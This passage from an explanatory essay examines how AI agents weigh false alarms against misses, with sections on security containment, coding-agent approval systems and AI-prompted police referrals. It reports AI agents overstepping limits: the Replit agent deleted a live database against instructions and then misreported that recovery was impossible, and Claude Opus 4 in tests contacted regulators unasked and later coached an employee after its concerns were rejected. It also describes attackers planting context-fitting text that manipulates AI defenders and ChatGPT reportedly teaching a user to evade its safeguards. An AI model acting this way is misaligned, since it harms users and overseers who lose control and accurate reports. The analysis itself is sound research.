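Barnes calls Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it had the fewest incidents with wrongful actions and waited until about step 11 to act, whereas GPT-5.2 acted at about step 4. The difference looks smaller in the last column. Sonnet made fewer mistakes largely because it acted in fewer incidents, and when it did act it was not much more accurate than the others. Waiting helps only if the agent uses the time to gather evidence about the machine it is going to cut off, and Sonnet did not use its extra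 time this way. It had looked at trustworthy evidence about the target before only 39% of its actions, compared with 38% for GPT-5.2 and 54% for DeepSeek.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may show more restraint. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. But each incident contained a real attack, so the test didn't measure how often a model would act on a network with no attack, where any action would be wrong.

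### Fixed rules around the model

A company can use a language model without letting it decide what happens to a machine. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, built such a system for university networks. Fixed rules sort each alert by its type and frequency before the model sees it:

- The system may contain a high-risk alert at once, if current policy allows it.
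- A medium-risk alert waits for an administrator's approval.
- A low-risk alert goes on a watchlist, and repeated activity can move it up.

The model explains the alert and suggests what to investigate, but it cannot change the risk level or the firewall. The system checks a list of protected addresses twice, the second time just before it acts. Blocks can expire automatically, and administrators can reverse them. If the system crashes halfway through an action and cannot determine whether the block took effect, it holds the case for a person and does not try again.

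In the laboratory, the rules sorted all 30 test alerts as intended. With the rules and a prepared reference text alone, all 30 analyses passed the automatic checks. Adding the very small language model reduced that number to 18 and took about 38 seconds more per alert. Huynh and colleagues set the system's thresholds by hand, not from real traffic, and did not measure how often it would block legitimate users, so the tests don't show whether the rules are good.

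Canale's recommended design seems to do the opposite with high-risk alerts by sending them straight to people. Huynh and colleagues want to avoid delay in containing a serious attack, while Canale wants to stop the model from dismissing one. In Canale's design, the model may close only lower-risk alerts, and only when it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached people regardless of the model's answers. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its answers.

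Canale's detection system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of other types. A fixed policy can limit which alerts a model dismisses, but it can't help with attacks that never raise one.

Another problem with sorting by risk level is that a high-risk alert may be false. The level reflects how serious the attack would be if it were real. The case for acting without approval depends more on how much harm a mistaken action would do and how quickly someone could undo it. A workstation that reconnects by itself after a set time is a good candidate for automatic isolation, but a server that every student needs during an exam is a poor one, even when the alert is high-risk.

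### Alarms that an attacker sets off on purpose

None of the nuclear false alarms was deliberate, but attackers can study an automated defender and may find it easier to trick it into shutting down a company's systems than to do so themselves. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, that an attacker could under some conditions use Defender's automatic response to disable all of an organisation's user accounts. According to daily.dev, a researcher demonstrated this by imitating the signs of a serious attack, and the disabled accounts included those of the administrators.

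Raising the confidence threshold does little to stop an attacker from deliberately triggering false alarms, because the attacker imitates the signals that produce high confidence. Requiring several signals to agree also helps less than usual, because one person can produce all of them. Microsoft's 99% figure doesn't rule out the problem, because it describes past detections, and a new trick could quickly change the proportion of false ones.

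A limit on the total number of accounts the system can disable without approval is more promising. Disabling one account by mistake is a nuisance, but disabling all of them stops the company from working. A system that evaluates each account separately may never factor in that combined loss. It could disable the first few accounts on its own and then require a person's approval for more, although the pause would help a real attacker who had taken over many accounts.

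Attackers can also manipulate an AI defender through text, because it has to read emails, file names and log entries that they wrote. Barnes planted misleading text in such places. Crude commands rarely worked, but the models acted on the most effective kind of text, which fitted the context of the incident, in 15% to 25% of incidents.

Attackers can use the same weakness to stop a defender from responding. Canale let a simulated attacker rewrite the text it controlled and try again after seeing each verdict. Plausible excuses for the activity worked much better than instructions to the model. Within eight tries, the attacker got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks that the model had not already dismissed. Gemini 4 closed 17% within four tries. The same method hid none of the seven attacks tried against Canale's full design. In two of them, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another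 alert about the same attack, which the attacker could not alter, stayed open.

Microsoft recommends keeping attack disruption on and adjusting it for different groups of devices. It lets customers exempt particular accounts but advises against this because an exempt account is useful to an intruder. It also says the security team can undo every automatic action. But someone has to be able to log in to do that, which is a good reason to exempt at least one closely guarded administrator account.

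## Coding agents that must ask before they act

A coding agent writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. It needs a way to detect when its next step may be dangerous, so that it can stop and ask a person. A false alarm interrupts someone over a harmless step, while a missed danger may let the agent delete a database.

People who have to answer hundreds of a coding agent's questions stop reading them, and the questions then protect very little. The F/(F + M) rule doesn't account for this because it treats each question separately. It seems to require a very low threshold, and so a great many questions, because an unnecessary question takes a few seconds while losing a database can be very expensive.

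### How an agent asks

The simplest check is a permission prompt, where the agent shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

Fixed rules reduce how often an agent has to ask. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the usual order, in which the software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on an approved list, and sends the rest to a person. They sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Many agents also work in a sandbox, a restricted area where their commands can change only certain files and often cannot reach the internet. These agents have to ask only before acting outside the sandbox.

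Lists of allowed or blocked commands work poorly when the same command can be harmless in one case and destructive in another. Deleting an old copy of some code is fine if the user made it, but not if a colleague still needs it. Several companies have therefore added a classifier, a second language model that judges whether the user has authorised the step. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, because an agent can finish its task and still do damage through steps nobody approved.

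### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze and, according to the AI Incident Database, had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the live database without first showing him the command.

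Both instructions were text in a conversation, and apparently no software required Lemkin's approval before the command ran. The agent also had access to the live production database, although it was only doing development work. An approval prompt that the agent could not skip would probably have been enough in this case, because Lemkin was paying attention and had already ruled out any change.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version. Lemkin wrote in a post, which LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked, though Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted as it did.

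Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. The separation is the best of these changes because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. An agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it, however badly it misreads an instruction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, concludes that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model.

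### People who approve almost everything

When software does enforce a prompt, safety depends on how people answer it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

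Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would make repetition seem to matter more than it does. Even so, a check that misses an obvious danger more than five times in six is very weak.

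People stop looking closely at approval requests when nearly all the earlier ones were harmless, a problem developers call approval fatigue. Psychologists had already found a related problem, complacency, in people who monitor automated systems. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not overcome it. Developers supervising an agent often have such competing tasks, because they use the agent to free up time for other work.

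In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and the rest (67%). It was higher among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These self-reports from volunteers cannot show cause and effect, but they give little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents will make them more careful.

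Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had chosen to approve every action automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

False alarms waste users' attention, and they can also lead users who tire of harmless questions to switch off the important ones. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may therefore have moved from approving each step ("in the loop")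 to watching the work ("on the loop").

### What the classifiers catch

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts. In August 2026 the company began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The classifier doesn't check actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project, which developers can review and reverse.

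The remaining actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is quick and has instructions to err towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to the second stage, which reasons before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overreaching actions, which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged later.

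| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, asking the agent to clean up a proposed change is not consent to overwrite the project's history.

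With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The collection also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be more likely to miss. In the experiment with the testers, the classifier did better, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands, but those were meant to be obvious, while real overreach tends to look like a sensible attempt to finish the job. Anthropic warns that auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

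OpenAI uses a similar reviewer in Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what happened to a typical 10,000 actions inside the company:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of these refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

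The sandbox prevented far more questions than the reviewer did. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation accordingly advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first.

The reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, though some of those refusals may have been right, since people approve things so readily. It missed 9.7% of the overreaching actions in a synthetic test set. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. They give no miss rate. These figures can't be used to rank the three products, because each company chose its own test cases and counted different things.

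### Why fewer questions can stop more

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which asks more often can be less safe, because every question uses up some of the reviewer's limited attention. Anthropic's error rates allow a rough test of this idea. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is overreaching and that a person has to decide on every action the classifier flags. For 10,000 actions, the numbers are:

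| Who gets asked about what | Questions | Overreaching actions among them | Share of questions that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees every action | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Person sees what the first stage flags | about 860 | 9.3 | 1 in 92 |
| Person sees what both stages flag | about 48 | 8.3 | 1 in 6 |

A person with unlimited attention would do best by seeing everything. But with both stages, 83% of the overreaching actions still reach the person, so the person will stop more of them if being asked less often makes the person at least 1.2 times as likely to refuse each one, whatever the base rate. Anthropic's testers were more than three times as likely to refuse the dangerous command early in a session as after 50 prompts. At those rates, a person asked 10,000 questions would stop an average of 0.5 overreaching actions, and a person asked 48 would stop an average of 1.4. The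 real gain might be larger, because people also find targets more reliably when targets are common, as the baggage-screening experiment showed.

Stopping 1.4 out of ten is still poor, and auto mode doesn't rely on people in this way. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach. It prompts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry without interrupting the user.

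Less harmful false alarms would normally justify a lower threshold, but the limit of 20 blocks per session restricts how far it can be lowered. A session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have helped very little in the experiment. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), but 15% of the ones it blocked. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so the two checks were not independent.

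In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) would rather improve the human check. They argue that long use of automated systems wears down the skills people need to supervise them. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to notice fatigue.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger, but they evidently read it. A person's attention is probably best used on a few questions about plans and irreversible steps, with a classifier handling the routine ones.

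### Steps that nobody ruled out

Outside tests have found much higher miss rates than the companies did. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate as high as 81% in one test of Claude Code's auto mode. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. The agents' permission checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the steps that went beyond the permitted scope.

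The checkers also blocked many authorised steps. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope steps and 37% of the authorised ones, so a block had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 and was very weak evidence of overreach. The samples are small, and the checker's answers vary. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope steps again, it approved 10 on one occasion and 16 on another.

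Of the 143 out-of-scope steps, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in the output the agent had seen. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent proposed deleting someone else's. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but this limit was not in the request. No checker could have known the rule, though a cautious one could have asked. The high miss rates therefore partly reflect how vague the requests were, which makes them a poor guide to ordinary use, where a longer conversation may make the limits clearer.

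Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, jobs or services the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same steps again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope steps approved, before and after | Authorised steps blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

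Both kinds of error fell at once, as they do with a better sensor. Replacing the Codex and Qwen Code checkers with stronger models from the same companies had not reduced misses. The agents also behaved better, and none proposed an out-of-scope step when they repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence.

Some errors remained because a checker can rate a step as lacking permission and still approve it. In one run with the added sentences, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope steps as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, mostly because they looked small or reversible. Approving them is reasonable if only the potential harm matters, but a user who has set a limit presumably expects the agent to keep to it.

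The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Users would have to write their own, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would write them well. In Yan's experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

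People who set rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the others (about 11 instead of 18), so fatigue doesn't explain this. They may have felt that setting rules had already protected them. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since one of the overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

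A limit on one task, such as "delete only my own files", may be easier to write than a standing rule about all deletions. But Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or mistaken limits, which busy users are likely to write.

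## AI systems that report people to the authorities

When an AI system mistakenly reports someone to the police or a regulator, nobody can take the report back, and the person affected may not have known that any software was checking. By contrast, a coding agent that oversteps mostly damages files.

AI systems can prompt reports to the authorities in two ways. An agent working inside a company may conclude that it has found a crime and contact a regulator without first asking a person. Or an AI company's software may flag something a user typed to a chatbot, and the company's staff then decide whether to tell the police.

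### What Claude Opus 4 did in tests

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests in invented situations where the model's users were doing something seriously wrong. Testers gave the model a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". In these tests, it frequently locked users out of systems or sent bulk e-mails to journalists and law enforcement.

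In one test, Claude was the information assistant of a simulated drug company and had an e-mail tool. Its instructions were to follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. A simulated user asked a simple question that had little to do with any crime. Claude searched the records and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general before the user could step in, copying the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica. It reported that executives planned to hide 55 of 142 serious adverse events in a drug trial, pass off three deaths as unrelated to the drug, and destroy the original data on 14 November.

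Anthropic called this kind of intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle", but warned that it could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. The agent's report was a misfire in a literal sense, because the company, the drug and the dead patients were all invented. In a real office, similar files might belong to a training exercise for compliance staff. Someone could also forge a memo and leave it where a rival's agent would read it, much as attackers can trick security software into disabling a company's accounts.

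Anthropic also ran 414 automated test conversations per model, and another model scored them for ten kinds of behaviour, including attempted whistleblowing. A classifier searched the conversations for surprising, high-impact actions of any kind that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 for Opus 4 (14%), 45 for Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. The gap between 58 and 45 could be due to chance. Testers had chosen many of the situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use.

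When it released the model, Anthropic said the behaviour had appeared only in tests with broad tool access and special instructions to take initiative, but the system card also describes similar, milder actions after subtler instructions. A business could easily tell an agent to act boldly without thinking of regulators. One careless sentence in an agent's instructions can delegate authority with no conditions, whereas Eisenhower spent more than two years settling the conditions under which a commander could act alone.

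### When other models report

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested models from several developers on staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Encouraging an agent to act morally raised the rate substantially, while a more complicated task lowered it, as did more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. None of these changes affected the strength of the evidence of wrongdoing, so they seem to have shifted the agents' threshold for reporting.

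Anthropic tested models with Petri, an automated tool it released in October 2025, and found that some tried to report companies for explicitly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than trying to reduce harm. A secret memo and a complicit boss would fit such a pattern even if no one was in danger.

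### Why Claude may not report on its own

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave and which the company uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. The stated reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has not set up support for this kind of reporting by AI.

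Anthropic accepts that such a report could in principle be justified in a severe case, once Claude had exhausted its other options. It admits that the rule may keep Claude from doing what an exemplary human professional would do. Claude can still object or refuse to continue the work. It can also report a concern through a channel that someone with the proper authority has set up for that purpose, which is a form of pre-delegated authority.

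Human whistleblowers risk their jobs and can face punishment for lying, which gives a regulator some reason to believe them. An AI agent risks nothing comparable, so its report is weaker evidence. Thousands of companies may also use the same model, so a single flaw in its judgement could produce the same false accusation many times.

But failing to report can also harm people. If the drug trial had been real, patients could have had heart attacks and strokes that an accurate label would have prevented. Under the F/(F + M) rule, banning unauthorised reports is equivalent to setting the threshold at 100%, which no evidence can exceed.

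Anthropic's defenders can answer that M includes only the harm the agent's report would have averted. In an office full of people, someone else may notice the fraud, and the agent's refusal to help may prompt them to investigate. This answer gets weaker as companies replace staff with agents. A company that automates its data analysis also removes the analysts who might have noticed 55 missing adverse events and called a regulator. An authorised reporting channel would help, but fraudulent executives are unlikely to set one up unless the law requires it.

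The ban seems right for now, mainly because the clean-water reports suggest that models would accuse many innocent people. The case for the ban depends on how many people still see the files and on whether models improve, so Anthropic was wise to call it temporary.

The rule is also unclear in borderline cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude raised concerns with a company's leadership, and a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour", and the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, called it "AI out of control" even if the motives were ethical.

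The employee would still have decided whether to report, and anyone who asks a chatbot how to report a fraud deserves a useful answer. But it is troubling that Claude carried on after the person in charge had said no. If an agent can get around a ban on reporting by persuading a person to report instead, leaving the decision to a human may be a weak safeguard.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

DW reports that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

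The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required.

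The decision was evidently close. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated it. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson, adds that some of them wanted to contact the police but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is not a neutral source, but its account is consistent with the other reports.

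Edelson relates a second reason, which OpenAI gave to the Globe and Mail newspaper: referring users too often could cause a young person "distress" if officers turned up unannounced. That distress is a real harm, even if the reason sounds feeble after eight deaths, and in June 2025 the reviewers had to weigh it without knowing what would happen.

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI's staff got it wrong, because most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT are still secret. Outsiders can't tell whether the staff misapplied a sensible rule or correctly applied a bad one. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California and that its attorney general says the company refused to give the province the chat history. An American journalist has since revealed some of the chats and reported that ChatGPT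 taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. The Canadian government said this raised "serious questions", according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack. Once the shooter's name was public, the company found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT, and it may have made her harder to watch because the company no longer knew which account was hers.

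### How OpenAI changed its rule

OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible by the time O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026. Reviewers could refer a user even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

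O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" earlier, probably before the shooting. If so, OpenAI adopted a rule before the attack that would have sent this user's name to the police, but apparently did not apply it to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary mentions no review of the old cases that had come closest to a referral, though this precaution would have taken little work.

The newer policy, in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". "Imminent" now has to be read rather loosely. If it means that violence is about to happen, the reviewers were right in June 2025, because the attack was eight months away. A rule that would have caught this user has to cover people who seem dangerous but have no date in mind, and there are many more of them than people about to attack.

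It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police might have found weapons or got her help, or they might have talked to her once and left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, described the apology as "grossly insufficient" and has called for a national threshold for AI companies.

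### What a looser rule would do

O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. In a group that large, where few people plan serious violence, even a very accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose there are 500 million users and that one in a million, or 500 people, plans serious violence in a given year. These figures and the rates in the first two rows below are illustrative assumptions. Those rows describe roughly the same detector at two thresholds.

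| | Stricter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real planners referred (assumed) | 40% | 80% |
| Share of other users referred (assumed) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Real planners referred in a year | 200 | 400 |
| Other users referred in a year | 500 | 50,000 |
| Referrals that are correct | 2 in 7 | 1 in 126 |

The looser rule finds 200 more people who are planning violence, but police also receive 49,500 more false reports, or about 250 for each extra planner. If ten times as many users were planning violence, about one report in 14 would be correct. Police who find nothing after 13 of every 14 reports may start to treat them as routine and give a correct one less attention than it needs.

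A supporter of the looser rule could argue that 250 short, polite visits are justified if they stop one killer, and that may be so. But a visit to a real planner will not always stop the violence. If it does so one time in ten, the rule produces about 2,500 false reports for each attack prevented. How acceptable that is depends heavily on what the police do when they arrive.

OpenAI's actual numbers are much closer to the stricter rule. The company made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate, assuming 500 million users, it would wrongly refer about two users in a million each year even if every referral were false. So the flexible criteria have not sent the police an overwhelming number of referrals. But Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals by outcome and no figure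 for an earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot estimate how many were false or how many dangerous users the company missed.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child abuse material to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026, around 300 times the rate of its violence referrals. US law requires companies to make those reports, and software can match many images against files already known to be illegal. No such list exists for threats, because the same sentence may be a plan, a joke or a line from a thriller. A legal duty to report violent talk could produce a similar number of reports, but with far less accuracy.

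Human review helps, and OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. But they are still reading what the user typed, so they cannot see whether the user owns a gun or is laughing. In most cases, the first independent evidence comes when a police officer visits the user.

### What happened when the police came

The clearest documented false alarm ended on 2 December 2026 in Namyangju, near Seoul. A man in his 40s, annoyed with Claude's answers, had threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed his message and user details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers searched for explosives while a tactical unit stood by. They found nothing dangerous and closed the case.

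The man sent the message on 24 November and later told police that he was angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke, according to 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*. Anthropic reportedly forwarded the message at once, but the police arrived eight days later, which would have been far too late to stop an imminent bombing. If the authorities thought they had eight days, they also had time for a gentler check, such as a phone call or a visit by two local officers. But a call would have warned a real bomber, and the man had threatened to send explosives as freight, so the police had some reason for caution.

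A case in Brazil is harder to classify as a true or false alarm. A 36-year-old farmer spent almost two months discussing violence with ChatGPT, including, police say, a plan to kill his eight-year-old son by 20 June. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and police arrested the man on 19 June. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. A police official said that everything OpenAI had reported was confirmed, but the farmer's lawyer said his client had been talking nonsense. The farmer had not been charged at the time of the BBC's report, which InternetUA reprinted as *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026).

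He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Fairly weak evidence was enough to justify stopping him the day before the supposed killing, because a child might have died. Holding him for weeks required stronger evidence, since by then the police had had time to test the bottles and search his phone. According to Rijo, his lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation. ChatGPT's replies might show whether he was answering a leading question or playing along with a story, so a company that reports someone to the authorities should send both sides.

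Some referrals look justified. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI told the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He also claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. Even a correct alarm can contain false details, and officers who expect a gun may be quicker to shoot.

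In another Florida case, Claude's safety systems reportedly flagged an alleged threat against a sheriff's office, and an arrest followed. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) attributes this account to an arrest report, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because an arrest or a tactical unit outside a block of flats makes the news, but a quiet visit that finds nothing probably doesn't. OpenAI linked to two reports of arrests or investigations as evidence that its referrals were working.

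### Steps short of calling the police

A company has milder options than a referral when a case is doubtful. OpenAI already alerts parents who have linked their accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on hurting someone, and may pause an account if this happens repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A novelist whose account is paused by mistake loses an afternoon of work, so the threshold for a pause can be much lower than for a referral. But a pause doesn't protect a possible victim, and the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows how easily someone can return.

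The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, named after the American telephone numbers for crisis support and emergencies, proposes that companies report a threat to police only if a person has reviewed it and found it credible, specific and imminent. Companies could use discretion in less clear cases, and could direct people in a crisis to the support line. They would also have to publish their escalation policy and follow it.

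The word "specific" would make this rule stricter than OpenAI's current one, which allows a referral without a named target, method or time. It would keep many jokes and outbursts from being reported to the police, but it might also have excluded the Tumbler Ridge account. Eby and the Canadian ministers would presumably reject it for that reason. Anyone who wants a rule loose enough to include that account should say how many police visits over false alarms they would accept.

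The companies now have an incentive to loosen their rules for reporting people. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a miss, while the burden of a false alarm falls mostly on the person reported and the police. A company that counts only its own losses will set F too low and report too many people. Publishing the errors would partly counteract this. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, and the most useful figure would be how many of the people it referred turned out to pose no danger.

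## Setting thresholds, waiting times and delegated authority for AI agents

A company that suspects a user of planning violence can pause the account before it calls the police. Most AI agents also have milder and more drastic options, from writing a log entry to erasing a disk. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much evidence each action needs, when the agent should wait, and what it may do without asking.

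### A threshold for each action

The F/(F + M) rule compares one action with doing nothing. When an agent could take several actions, each should be compared with the next milder one. Suppose a security agent suspects that an intruder controls a laptop, and the losses in hours of work are as follows:

| Action | Loss if there is no intruder | Loss if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2,000 |
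| Isolate the laptop for an hour | 1 | 200 |
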